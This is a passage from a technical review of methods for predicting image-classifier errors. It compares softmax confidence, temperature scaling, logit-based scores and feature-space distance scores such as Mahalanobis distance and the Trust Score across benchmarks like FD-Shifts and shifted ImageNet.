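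In Cattelan and Silva's experiments on 84 ImageNet classifiers, those with very high confidences tended to rank their errors well, while those whose rankings were easy to improve had more moderate confidences. This suggested the opposite of what Cattelan and Silva had first expected, which was that overconfidence caused poor rankings. They suspect that the cause is training methods that soften the labels, such as label smoothing, which trains the network to give the labelled class somewhat less than 100%, and mixup, which blends pairs of images along with their labels.

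### What temperature scaling changes

Temperature scaling, the most popular way to calibrate a trained network, divides every logit by the same positive number T, the temperature, before softmax. Developers usually choose T on labelled held-out data. A temperature above 1 evens out the probabilities, and one below 1 concentrates them on the top class. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) notes that this never changes the predicted class, so accuracy stays the same. It also gives an equivalent method for when only the probabilities are available, which is to raise each one to the power 1/T and rescale them to add up to one. Temperature scaling also doesn't change how inputs rank by maximum logit or logit margin, since it divides every input's value by the same number.

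Several papers say that the order of softmax confidences stays the same too. *Legitimate ground-truth-free metrics for deep uncertainty classification scoring* (2024) says so, as do Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* Oberman and colleagues left temperature scaling out of their results on the ground that it would not change their bins. The claim is true for two classes but not in general. Numbering the classes from the highest logit down, the largest probability satisfies

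1/p₁ = 1 + exp(−(z₁ − z₂)/T) + exp(−(z₁ − z₃)/T) + …

With two classes, confidence depends only on the gap between the two logits, so changing the temperature doesn't change how inputs rank. With more classes, confidence depends on the gaps between the top logit and each of the others, and the temperature changes how much each gap counts. At very low temperatures, the gap to the second-highest logit dominates, so the ranking approaches that of the logit margin. At very high temperatures, the ranking approaches that of the top logit minus the average logit.

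Images A and B above show the reversal. Halving the temperature squares their class probabilities before rescaling, which raises A's confidence from 60% to 70% and B's from 55% to 75%. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives a four-class example in which a temperature of 0.3 raises confidences of 45% and 40% to 59% and 77%.

The effect also appears in measurements. In *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026), a temperature of about 15 lowered the error AUROC of softmax confidence from 0.841 to 0.789, averaged over ten training runs. Most of the drop came between temperatures of 1 and 10, and the curve was nearly flat after that, which is consistent with the order of inputs approaching its high-temperature limit. In Kalita and Singh's own results, temperature scaling moved AUROC from 0.950 to 0.951 on one of four datasets, which could not happen if the order were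 fixed.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, claim more carefully that calibration rarely changes the ranking, and so does little to help a system decide which predictions to accept. This is reasonable when the temperature is chosen to calibrate the probabilities, but one chosen to improve the ranking can help much more, as Cattelan and Silva's results show below.

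### Why maximum logit and energy miss errors

Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

z₁ = log p₁ + log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

The maximum logit therefore combines softmax confidence with the overall level of the logits, which is the negative energy. Softmax removes this level, since adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The level can help detect unfamiliar inputs, because networks tend to produce larger logits for the kinds of input they were trained on.

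Maximum logit and energy are much less useful for finding errors on familiar inputs than for detecting unfamiliar ones. Suppose a ten-class network produces logits of 10 for "cat", 9.9 for "dog" and 0 for everything else. The image clearly shows a cat or a dog, but the choice between them is almost a coin toss, and softmax confidence is 52%. Another image has a logit of 5 for "cat" and 0 for the rest, which gives a confidence of 94%. Both scores rate the first image as safer.

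Kalita and Singh measured how much this hurts error prediction on ordinary test images. They took four pretrained image networks, trained a new last layer on each of four datasets, and repeated everything three times. Average error AUROC was 0.876 for softmax confidence, 0.874 for logit margin, 0.870 for entropy, 0.804 for maximum logit and 0.784 for energy. On photographs of landscapes and streets, energy scored 0.686 and softmax confidence 0.892. They attribute energy's lower scores to the newly trained last layers, which left the scale of the logits uncalibrated, so the gap may be smaller for networks trained in full.

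### The FD-Shifts benchmark

The largest test of softmax confidence against alternatives is the 2022 benchmark FD-Shifts. It covers six image datasets: animals photographed by wildlife cameras (iWildCam), objects in 13 broad categories (BREEDS), tissue samples (CAMELYON), house numbers (SVHN), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For each dataset, Jaeger and colleagues trained small convolutional networks and a larger vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet.

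The benchmark tests the scores on ordinary test images and on three kinds of distribution shift: new varieties of known classes, images corrupted in 15 ways (such as noise or blur) at five strengths, and classes absent from the training data. Some of the absent classes are similar to the known ones and others are very different. Every prediction on an absent class counts as a failure. The test on absent classes leaves out misclassified ordinary test images to keep the focus on those failures.

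The competing scores included softmax confidence, entropy and maximum logit, as well as versions of these averaged over 50 runs with dropout. Three methods changed the training: ConfidNet, Deep Gamblers, which trains the network with an extra "abstain" output, and a method by DeVries and Taylor that learns a confidence value alongside the classes. The comparison for the transformer also included Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's feature vector lies from those of the training classes.

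These are the results for the convolutional networks on ordinary test images. The figures are AURC multiplied by 1,000, so lower is better.

| Score | iWildCam | BREEDS | CAMELYON | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 62.3 | 8.19 | 10.1 | 70.2 | 5.62 | 4.85 |
| Softmax confidence, dropout average | 52.6 | 7.79 | 6.93 | 67.0 | 5.23 | 4.75 |
| Entropy | 62.7 | 8.21 | 10.1 | 77.0 | 5.59 | 4.85 |
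| Maximum logit | 90.2 | 11.7 | 10.1 | 87.6 | 6.38 | 5.49 |
| ConfidNet | 143 | 8.30 | 5.04 | 72.7 | 5.32 | 4.81 |
| Deep Gamblers | 101 | 11.0 | 4.08 | 89.8 | 5.39 | 5.68 |
| DeVries and Taylor | 95.8 | 9.71 | 33.8 | 91.3 | 5.22 | 7.27 |

The softmax baseline that Jaeger and colleagues found best overall includes the dropout average. ConfidNet beat plain softmax confidence on three of the six datasets, but it beat the dropout average only on CAMELYON. Dropout averaging takes 50 runs per image and changes the classifier's accuracy, so its lead does not come purely from better ranking. Plain softmax confidence was more consistent than the three trained methods, each of which did far worse than it on at least one dataset.

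The transformer trained on CIFAR-100 shows how the order depends on the kind of failure. The figures are again AURC times 1,000.

| Test images | Softmax confidence | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14.2 | 23.5 | 21.4 |
| Corrupted | 69.0 | 79.0 | 83.4 |
| New varieties of known classes | 70.0 | 86.1 | 158 |
| New classes, similar (CIFAR-10) | 238 | 226 | 219 |
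| New classes, very different (house numbers) | 456 | 452 | 470 |

Mahalanobis distance is the only score here computed directly from the feature vector. It did worse than softmax confidence on ordinary images for all six datasets, but it was better at flagging many of the new classes. So the distance contains information that softmax confidence lacks, but in this benchmark that information was mostly about whether the network had seen such a class before. FD-Shifts did not test whether adding the distance to softmax confidence helps, which it could do even if the distance does worse on its own.

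The benchmark also revealed a fault in how people usually compute the softmax confidence baseline. With standard 32-bit numbers, very high confidences round to exactly 1, so they can no longer be ranked. This affected 82% of the transformer's predictions on CIFAR-10, where switching to 64-bit numbers raised its error AUROC from 0.859 to 0.949. A method that appears to beat softmax confidence on an accurate transformer may therefore do so only because of rounding. Jaeger and colleagues used 64-bit numbers throughout, and suggest temperature scaling before softmax as another remedy.

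### Whether the finding has held

Results from 2026 mostly agree with those of FD-Shifts for unmodified output-layer scores on ordinary data. In Kalita and Singh's tests on convolutional networks, softmax confidence had an AUROC within 0.004 of the best score's on every dataset. On transformers, logit margin did slightly better than softmax confidence, with an AUROC of 0.895 against 0.891.

Kuboyama used AUGRC to compare softmax confidence, entropy and probability margin on two networks for each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Each score was best at least once. The differences were so small that identifying the best score with certainty required labels for 68 to 91% of the 10,000 test images, so the choice among the three matters little in practice. Traub and colleagues' comparison with AUGRC showed that the ranking in FD-Shifts also depends partly on its use of AURC.

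The main exception comes from repairing the logits. Cattelan and Silva used 5,000 labelled ImageNet images to tune each score and 45,000 to test it, and repeated this for ten random splits. Their most successful repair subtracts the average logit z̄ from every logit, divides by a measure of the overall size of the results, and takes the largest:

s(x) = −(z₁ − z̄) / (Σₖ |zₖ − z̄|ᵖ)^(1/p)

The exponent p is the only setting to tune. A large p makes the largest logits count most, so small errors in the logits of unlikely classes hardly affect the score. The next table gives the normalized AURC for the two networks examined most closely. On this measure, 0 is a perfect ranking and 1 is a random one.

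| Score | Labels for tuning | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | no | 0.440 | 0.184 |
| Same, temperature chosen for calibration | yes | 0.351 | 0.185 |
| Same, temperature chosen for AURC | yes | 0.196 | 0.184 |
| Logit margin | no | 0.194 | 0.205 |
| Maximum logit | no | 0.768 | 0.338 |
| Maximum logit, repaired | yes | 0.169 | 0.202 |

EfficientNet is the more accurate of the two classifiers, but its ranking was much worse. With plain softmax confidence, no threshold brought its error rate below 5%. After tuning, it could reach a 2% error rate while answering 55% of inputs. On VGG16, nothing improved meaningfully on softmax confidence.

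Of the 84 classifiers, 58 gained noticeably from the repair, while the other 26, like VGG16, did not. Without tuning, maximum logit, entropy and DOCTOR did not noticeably beat softmax confidence on any of them. The logit margin, which needs no labels, often did, but it made VGG16 worse. An operator therefore needs some labelled data to find out which kind of network they have. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, fewer than 500 images were enough to tune the repaired maximum logit almost perfectly.

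The gains also carried over to shifted data, although the tuning had used only clean images. A ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 80.8% on clean images to 58.9% at the second of five corruption levels. Rejecting uncertain predictions could restore the original accuracy while keeping predictions for 52.3% of the corrupted images with softmax confidence and 58.6% with the repaired score.

Relative uncertainty gives less consistent gains. Dadalto and colleagues set the threshold so that the system accepts 95% of correct predictions, then measured the share of errors it also accepts. For a DenseNet trained normally on CIFAR-10, this share was 32.7% with softmax confidence, 21.5% with DOCTOR and 18.3% with relative uncertainty. On CIFAR-100, DOCTOR and relative uncertainty tied at 41.5%, against 45.1% for softmax confidence. When the CIFAR-10 network was trained with mixup, the share was 24.5% with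 DOCTOR and 37.6% with relative uncertainty. They tuned a temperature and a small change to the input image for both DOCTOR and relative uncertainty, which may explain some of the advantage over plain softmax confidence. The methods had similar AUROCs.

Because of these repairs, a score that uses the feature vector must be compared with repaired logits to show whether the features add information. Rabanser and Papernot found that only methods drawing on richer features improved the ranking meaningfully, and Shin and Kim's combination of softmax confidence with a feature distance matched or improved on softmax confidence in 382 of 385 tests on shifted data. But Shin and Kim's gains were largest where softmax confidence ranked errors badly, a fault that Cattelan and Silva repaired using the logits alone. An improvement over plain softmax confidence could therefore come from information that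 only the feature vector contains, or from correcting this fault, which a few hundred labels and one tuned exponent would also fix.

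## Distances and neighbours in feature space

Distance scores compare a new image's feature vector with those of the training images, on the assumption that a classifier is more often right about images that resemble the ones it learned from.

### Four distance scores

The simplest score represents each class by its centroid, the average feature vector μ of its training images. The error score is the straight-line distance from the new image to the centroid of the predicted class ŷ:

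s(x) = ‖h(x) − μ_ŷ‖

Straight-line distance treats every direction alike, although feature vectors vary much more in some directions than in others. Mahalanobis distance corrects for this:

s(x) = √( (h(x) − μ_ŷ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_ŷ) )

The covariance matrix Σ holds the variance of each feature within a class and the covariance of each pair of features. Suppose there are two uncorrelated features, and cats have a standard deviation of 2 on the first and 0.5 on the second. An image 2 units from the cat centroid along the first feature has a Mahalanobis distance of 2/2 = 1, which is ordinary for a cat, but an image 2 units away along the second has a distance of 2/0.5 = 4, which is very unusual.

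Developers usually estimate one covariance matrix Σ for all classes, because a single class rarely has enough images to estimate its own. ImageNet has about 1,300 training images per class, while Σ for a network with 768 features has nearly 300,000 distinct entries. Detectors of unfamiliar inputs usually use the smallest Mahalanobis distance to any class, rather than the distance to the predicted class.

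Centroids and covariances describe a class well only if its feature vectors form a single, roughly oval cloud. Nearest-neighbour methods don't assume this. They store the feature vectors of all the training images, usually pooled across classes, and use the distance from a new image's feature vector to its k-th nearest stored vector as the error score. Setting k above 1 makes the score less sensitive to a single stray training image.

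Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, proposed a score that compares two distances:

Trust Score = distance to the nearest example of any other class / distance to the nearest example of the predicted class

Suppose the network predicts "cat" for an image whose nearest stored cat is 2.0 away and whose nearest stored dog is 1.0 away. Its Trust Score is 1.0/2.0 = 0.5. If the network had predicted "dog", the Trust Score would be 2.0/1.0 = 2. Higher values mean more trust, so the error score is the reciprocal, which is 2 for "cat" and 0.5 for "dog". The nearest-neighbour distance with k = 1 is 1.0 for either prediction.

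Before measuring how far a new image is from each class, Jiang and colleagues remove the most isolated training examples of that class. They find the distance from each cat to its k-th nearest other cat, with k = 10, and discard the fraction α of cats with the largest distances. With 5,000 cats and α = 1/16, that removes about 312. Otherwise, a strange photograph or a dog labelled "cat" could make a new image seem close to the cats. They choose the α that best identifies errors in cross-validation on the training set.

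The next table compares the four scores for a network with 512 features trained on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10.

| Score | What it stores | Work for each new image | Use of training labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centroid distance | 10 centroids (5,120 numbers) | one distance | to group images by class |
| Mahalanobis distance | the centroids and a 512 × 512 matrix (about 267,000 numbers) | one multiplication by the matrix | to group images by class |
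| Nearest-neighbour distance | every feature vector (25.6 million numbers) | up to 50,000 distances | none |
| Trust Score | every feature vector that survives the filter, sorted by class | up to 50,000 distances | to sort images by class, and to choose α |

The filter adds a lot of computation before the first prediction because it compares every pair of images within each class, about 125 million pairs here. Jiang and colleagues skipped the filter for their image datasets and compressed the feature vectors to 20 dimensions. Approximate search methods reduce the computation further.

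### Where the Trust Score helped

Jiang and colleagues first tested the Trust Score on five small tabular datasets, using a neural network, a random forest and a logistic regression on each. They used half of each dataset to compute the Trust Score and the other half to test it. They ranked the test predictions by each score, then measured the share of errors among the least trusted predictions and the share of correct predictions among the most trusted. The Trust Score did better than the classifier's own confidence on all five datasets. It also did better than the ratio of the distances to the two nearest classes, which ignores the classifier's prediction.

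The Trust Score's lead shrank when a network was trained on handwritten digits for longer and became more accurate. This fits how the score works. It compares the classifier with a nearest-neighbour classifier, and their disagreements are useful only if the neighbours are fairly often right when the classifier is wrong. A more accurate classifier leaves fewer cases where it is wrong and the neighbours are right.

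The results were much weaker on images. Jiang and colleagues found little or no improvement over softmax confidence, and they call the CIFAR-100 result essentially negative. Their convolutional networks had test accuracies of 99.07% on handwritten digits (MNIST), 95.45% on house numbers, 93.56% on CIFAR-10 and 70.48% on CIFAR-100. Results were similar whether they used the logits, the layer before them or a compressed version of that layer.

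One possible reason, suggested in *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020), is that local distances become less meaningful in high-dimensional spaces. For random points with independent, normally distributed coordinates, the standard deviation of the distance between pairs is about half the mean in two dimensions, but only about 3% of it in 512, so there the nearest neighbour is hardly nearer than any other point. Feature vectors from a trained network are far from random, though, and compressing them to 20 dimensions did not fix the Trust Score's poor performance.

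A more likely reason is that the feature vectors come from the classifier being tested. If the network mistakes a dog for a cat, it has probably given the dog a feature vector close to those of cats, so the dog's neighbours match the wrong prediction. Distances between raw inputs, such as the columns of a table, don't depend on the classifier.

### What the theorem guarantees

Jiang and colleagues also prove a theorem about the Trust Score. It concerns the Bayes-optimal classifier, an ideal classifier that always picks the most probable class for an input. With enough training data, and for a margin γ between 0 and 1:

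- if the Trust Score is below 1 − γ, the prediction differs from the Bayes-optimal one
- if the Trust Score is above 1/(1 − γ), the two predictions are the same

With γ = 0.2, the limits are 0.8 and 1.25, and the theorem does not cover values between them. The full statement adds a correction to each limit, and these corrections shrink as the training set grows.

The theorem assumes that most examples of each class lie on a smooth, low-dimensional surface, and that the filter removes a larger share of examples than the share that is noise. It also assumes that the examples have a continuous density that never falls to zero on the surface and changes in a regular way at the edge of its dense region, and that every class has a nonzero probability of occurring. Under these assumptions, how quickly the method finds the dense regions depends on the dimension of the surface, which may be far below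 the number of features.

The most demanding assumption is that, for every possible input, if the distance to the dense region of class A is less than 1 − γ times the distance to that of class B, then A is the more probable label. This amounts to assuming that neighbours are a good guide to the label, and whether they are is the main thing a user would want to know.

Jiang and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't guarantee that the Trust Score can predict misclassification. Suppose a network maps a photograph of a dog to a feature vector deep among those of cats. Most images with such a vector show cats, so "cat" is the best guess from the vector alone. If the network predicts "cat", the Trust Score is high and the network agrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier, as the theorem states, but the prediction is wrong.

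A low Trust Score is more informative than a high one. If the theorem's assumptions hold and the score is low enough for the theorem to apply, the classifier's prediction differs from the Bayes-optimal one. The predicted class is then not the most probable one, so its probability is at most 50% and the prediction is wrong at least half the time.

### Other methods based on neighbours

The year before the Trust Score, *Distance-based Confidence Score for Neural Network Classifiers* (Mandelbaum, 2017) computed confidence from distances in the second-to-last layer. Mandelbaum first changed the training to make these distances more informative, using either a loss based on distances or adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network. The score predicted errors significantly better than the usual confidence scores, but the feature vectors of a network trained without these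 changes may hold less information about its errors.

*Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2022) replaces the Trust Score's fixed ratio with a learned function. Its method, NeighborAgg, finds the K nearest training examples in every class, with K = 10 for images, and turns each distance d into a similarity exp(−d). A small network uses all these similarities and the classifier's output probabilities to compute a trust value for the predicted class. Unlike the four scores above, NeighborAgg needs held-out labels. It can learn how many neighbours matter for each class and which classes resemble each other.

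Their error AUROCs for images also include the Trust Score and Mahalanobis distance.

| Dataset | Softmax confidence | Trust Score | Mahalanobis distance | NeighborAgg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.905 | 0.964 | 0.759 | 0.964 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 0.913 | 0.913 | 0.599 | 0.915 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.837 | 0.870 | 0.557 | 0.875 |

The Trust Score did much better here than in Jiang and colleagues' image tests, probably because the classifiers were weaker. On CIFAR-10, Mahalanobis distance was close to chance, with an error AUPRC of 0.23. Chance AUPRC equals the error rate, so the classifier probably got around a fifth of its predictions wrong, compared with 6.4% for Jiang and colleagues' network. On MNIST, softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.905, also well below the 0.97 in Hendrycks and Gimpel's test.

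On tabular data, Xiong and colleagues tested three datasets with three classifiers each, and the Trust Score beat the classifier's confidence in only three of the nine combinations. Its largest win was for logistic regression on letter recognition (0.958 against 0.853). Logistic regression can separate classes only with flat boundaries, so neighbours can provide a lot of information that it misses. On credit card defaults, the Trust Score did worse than confidence with every classifier. With the neural network, it scored 0.602 and confidence scored 0.690. People with similar records often differ in whether they default, so their neighbours are a poor guide.

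### Distances alone on shifted photographs

Shin and Kim's October 2026 comparison is a much harder test for distance scores because it uses large, accurate networks. They tested many scores individually, as well as the method that combines a distance with softmax confidence. They averaged error AUROC over 77 shifted versions of ImageNet, 75 of which are artificially corrupted (15 kinds of corruption at five strengths). The other two are ImageNet-A, which contains natural photographs that networks are especially likely to misclassify, and ImageNet-R, which contains renditions such as drawings and sculptures. The table shows results for a transformer (ViT-B/16) and two convolutional networks.

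| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| Trust Score | 0.826 | 0.836 | 0.807 |
| fDBD | 0.815 | 0.830 | 0.811 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.504 | 0.822 | 0.802 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.423 | 0.807 | 0.776 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.494 | 0.525 or 0.73 | 0.684 or 0.76 |

The last row has two values for each convolutional network because Shin and Kim's overall averages don't match their results for the separate kinds of shift. The separate results imply the higher values. Nearest-neighbour distance comes last on both networks with either value.

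Relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts an image's distance to the training data as a whole from its distance to the nearest class, so that the image doesn't get a high error score merely for being unlike every class. fDBD estimates the distance from a feature vector to the network's decision boundaries and divides it by the vector's distance from the average training feature vector.

Softmax confidence ranks first on all three networks, but the order of the other methods changes. Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC within 0.05 of softmax confidence on ConvNeXt-B, but only 0.423 on ViT-B/16. That is below chance, which means that wrong predictions tended to be closer to the training classes than right ones. On ObjectNet, a separate collection of 16,825 photographs of objects, Mahalanobis distance reached 0.800 with the same ViT-B/16 network, compared with 0.822 for softmax confidence. A method's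 result on one network and one kind of shift is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform on others.

Nearest-neighbour distance failed even more clearly on corrupted CIFAR-100 images, with AUROCs of 0.30 and 0.26 on two networks. Reversing the score would have given 0.70 and 0.74, but an operator without labels can't know to reverse it. Differences in the length of the feature vectors may be part of the problem. When Shin and Kim rescaled all feature vectors to the same length, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose from 0.62 to 0.75 on one of these networks, but only from 0.423 to 0.456 on ViT-B/16.

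The Trust Score was more stable, but over five networks and 77 test sets it matched or beat the AUROC of softmax confidence in only 17 of 385 cases. Its largest AUROC shortfall was 0.133, for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A. On excess AURC it matched or beat softmax confidence in 130 cases. Excess AURC gives the most weight to errors ranked as safest, so the Trust Score probably ranks some of the network's most confident errors as less safe, even where its overall ranking is worse. For example, for EfficientNet-B4 on images corrupted by weather effects, it had the lower AUROC (0.823 against 0.839) but the better excess AURC (0.0736 against 0.0782).

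Corrupted images make up 75 of the 77 test sets, so the averages hide a very different result on ImageNet-R.

| Score on ImageNet-R | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 | Swin-B | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.827 | 0.824 | 0.820 | 0.837 | 0.813 |
| fDBD | 0.856 | 0.837 | 0.853 | 0.868 | 0.851 |
| Trust Score | 0.776 | 0.780 | 0.799 | 0.829 | 0.809 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.534 | 0.625 | 0.825 | 0.842 | 0.829 |
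| Mahalanobis distance | 0.353 | 0.754 | 0.814 | 0.838 | 0.818 |

Here fDBD beat softmax confidence on all five networks, and nearest-neighbour distance did so on three. A plausible explanation is that renditions vary greatly in how much they differ from photographs, and the most abstract ones are both furthest from the training data and hardest to classify. Distance would then be less useful on a test set where every image has the same blur, because those images vary less in how far they are from the training data.

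These wins don't all come from the feature vector. The distance to a decision boundary depends only on the gaps between logits and on fixed weights, so fDBD takes just one number from the features, the distance to the average training image. A better score from the output layer could also account for part of the gain. On EfficientNet-B4, a generalized form of entropy called GEN reached 0.827 from the probabilities alone, closing about a third of the gap between softmax confidence and fDBD. But on ViT-B/16, GEN did slightly worse than softmax confidence while fDBD did much better, which is some evidence that the features add information about errors on this kind of data.

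### Why unusual is not the same as wrong

Three invented images show how a distance can rank errors badly even when it measures unusualness perfectly. The network predicts "cat" for all three.

| Image | Distance to nearest cat | Distance to nearest other class | Nearest-neighbour distance (k = 1) | Trust Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, near the training dogs | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Ordinary cat | 1.2 | 3.6 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
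| Cat of a rare breed | 6.0 | 12.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 |

The dog is the only image classified wrongly. It has the smallest nearest-neighbour distance of the three, because it looks like many training images, and the rare cat has the largest. Treating larger distances as more suspect therefore gives an error AUROC of 0. The Trust Score ranks the dog as the most suspect, which gives an AUROC of 1. Using the predicted class, by measuring the distance to the nearest cat, gives an AUROC of 0.5, because the dog ranks as more suspect than the third image but less suspect than the rare cat.

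An image's chance of being misclassified depends on how mixed the labels are among similar images and on whether the classifier picks the most common label. Neither depends directly on how many similar images are in the training set. A classifier can make many errors where cats and dogs overlap, even if the images there are close together, while an isolated group of images may be easy to classify.

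A feature vector can also move a long way without affecting the prediction. In a ten-class network with 512 features, the logits depend on at most ten directions in feature space. If an image's feature vector shifts in any of the other 502, its probabilities stay the same even as its distance from the training data grows. Such a shift might come from a strange object that the network should not have classified as a cat, or merely from a strange background behind an obvious cat, and distance can't distinguish the two.

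Distance in feature space is an imperfect measure of how unusual an input is. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that feature-based detectors test whether an input's features are far from those seen in training, not whether the input comes from a different distribution. A network that learned only to separate its training classes may give an unfamiliar object ordinary features. The best distance measure also depends on the unfamiliar inputs the network will receive, which developers don't know in advance. An error predictor based on distance therefore makes two uncertain inferences, from unusual features to an unusual input and from an unusual input to a wrong prediction.

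### Neural collapse and the choice of score

How much a distance can add to softmax confidence depends on how the network arranges its feature vectors. Late in training, the feature vectors of each class tend to bunch tightly around their mean. This is the central part of neural collapse. In the other three parts, the class means move to equal distances from their common centre and equal angles to each other, the last layer's weights line up with the class means, and the network comes to predict the class with the nearest mean.

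In a fully collapsed network, softmax confidence already contains much of what centroid distances measure. Let dₖ be an image's distance to the mean of class k. If the weights for each class equal a constant a times its mean, measured from the common centre, and the biases favour no class, the gap between two logits is

zᵢ − zⱼ = (a/2) (dⱼ² − dᵢ²)

With a = 2, an image 1 unit from the cat centroid and 2 units from the dog centroid has a logit gap of 4 − 1 = 3, which gives 95% for "cat" if these are the only classes. An image about 9.85 units from the cat centroid and 10 from the dog centroid has the same gap (100 − 97 = 3) and gets the same 95%. Softmax confidence depends only on the difference between the squared distances, so it doesn't show how far the image is from both classes. The distance to the predicted centroid does, as does a Trust Score computed from centroids, which falls from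 2.0 for the first image to 1.02 for the second. These measures show how unusual an image is, which helps predict errors only if the network's errors are related to unusualness.

Real networks only approach this state. Gogulapati's network had fitted its training data almost perfectly, yet the rank correlation between its centroid distance and softmax confidence was only about 0.39. Gogulapati suggests that the variation in centroid distance unrelated to confidence may be mostly noise for detecting errors, but did not test this or extend it to Mahalanobis distance, nearest neighbours or the Trust Score.

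In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) tested how the arrangement of feature vectors affects which scores work best. They compared 20 scores on a convolutional network trained from scratch (VGG-13) and a pretrained vision transformer, using CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a 20-class version of CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. They trained the convolutional network in three ways, using five random seeds for each. For each condition, they ranked the scores by AURC and AUGRC, then identified the top group of statistically indistinguishable scores.

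Scores based on the output probabilities were the best at predicting errors on ordinary test images for both kinds of network. GEN and softmax confidence were prominent in the top groups, as were confidence outputs learned during training on the convolutional network. This agrees with the FD-Shifts results for Mahalanobis distance. The benchmark's 20 scores did not include the Trust Score, so it is unknown from these results whether the Trust Score belongs in the top group.

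The results for unfamiliar inputs varied much more. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier sorted the unfamiliar datasets into near, middle and far groups by how much their content differed from the training data. They left out misclassified ordinary images so that finding errors would not improve a score's results.

| Unfamiliar inputs | Leading scores on VGG-13 | Leading scores on the transformer |
|---|---|---|
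| Near | energy, maximum logit | no single family |
| Middle | energy, fDBD, cosine similarity to class means | error in reconstructing the feature vector |
| Far | fDBD, cosine similarity to class means, logits scaled by nearest neighbours | mainly size of the residual and related scores |

They then measured neural collapse in each network with eight metrics, including the spread within classes relative to the spread between them, and how closely the weights match the class means. Networks with similar measurements tended to have similar rankings of scores (correlations between 0.31 and 0.68). Scores based on class means or decision boundaries did better in more collapsed networks, while those based on gradients or on reconstructing the feature vector did better in less collapsed ones. These correlations don't establish that collapse causes the change in ranking.

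The collapse measurements still helped predict which scores would work well. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used the VGG-13 results to train simple models that shortlist scores based on a network's collapse measurements, its training dataset and the near, middle or far group. They then applied these models unchanged to a ResNet-18. The best score on the shortlist came closer to the best of all 20 than any single fixed choice did. Compared with always using the strongest fixed score, it reduced the average gap in AUGRC by 51% for near inputs and 84% for far ones. The shortlists contained about four to seven scores, so a developer would still have to choose among them. Both networks are convolutional, and Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier warn that the method could fail on networks whose feature vectors are arranged in a qualitatively different way.

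## Combining feature information with softmax confidence

A distance score can predict errors well on its own and still add nothing to softmax confidence, if the errors it catches already have low confidence. To find out whether feature vectors add information, researchers have to check whether, among inputs with the same confidence, those with unusual feature vectors are wrong more often.

### Equal confidence, unequal error rates

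*Proximity-Informed Calibration for Deep Neural Networks* (Xiong, Deng and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example. A classifier assigns 70% confidence to every image in a set. Half the images have many close neighbours in feature space, and the classifier gets 90% of them right. The other half are more isolated, and it gets only 50% right. Its average accuracy is 70%, so it is perfectly calibrated, but softmax confidence can't rank the images because it is the same for all of them (AUROC 0.5). Ranking the isolated images as more likely to be wrong gives an AUROC of 0.74.

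*Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) uses the term "grouping loss" for the error that comes from giving many inputs the same confidence when their true chances of being right differ. *Beyond calibration* (2022) found that image and text classifiers can have substantial grouping loss even after recalibration. For ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, grouping loss was larger than the loss from poor calibration. A large grouping loss means that a second score could add useful information to the confidence, but it doesn't show which score would do so.

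Xiong, Deng and colleagues checked for the pattern from their example in 504 networks trained on ImageNet. They measured how isolated each image was by its average distance to its ten nearest neighbours in feature space. They then matched images from the most isolated fifth with images from the least isolated fifth by confidence. In over 80% of the networks, accuracy differed significantly between the matched groups, and it was generally lower for the more isolated images. The difference remained significant in 72% of the networks after a correction for testing so many. Transformers tended to have larger differences than convolutional networks, and temperature scaling did not noticeably reduce the differences.

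This is direct evidence that feature vectors contain information about errors that softmax confidence lacks, but it doesn't establish how much. With around 10,000 images per group, a difference of about one percentage point is statistically significant. The test also matched images only on their largest probability, so a better score from the output layer might account for part of the difference.

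### One direction out of 768

Shin and Kim give a geometric reason to expect feature vectors to help. Softmax confidence is a single number, so at any given feature vector there is only one direction in which it changes to first order:

∇ₕ p₁ = Wᵀ ∇_z p₁

A small step in this direction changes the confidence, but a small step at right angles to it has almost no effect. ViT-B/16 has 768 features, so its confidence is locally flat in the other 767 independent directions.

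The argument is correct, but it applies to any smooth single-number score. Even the exact probability of an error given the feature vector would be locally flat in 767 directions, yet no other function of the feature vector could rank errors better. Being flat in most directions is therefore not a defect in itself. A second score can help only if it changes in some direction in which confidence does not, and Shin and Kim acknowledge that this condition is necessary but not sufficient. Almost any other score meets it, including the logit margin.

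The argument also doesn't imply that the logits lose information. ViT-B/16 has 768 features and 1,000 ImageNet classes, so its weight matrix W has more rows than columns. If the columns are linearly independent (full column rank), one can reconstruct the feature vector exactly from the logits:

h = (WᵀW)⁻¹ Wᵀ (z − b)

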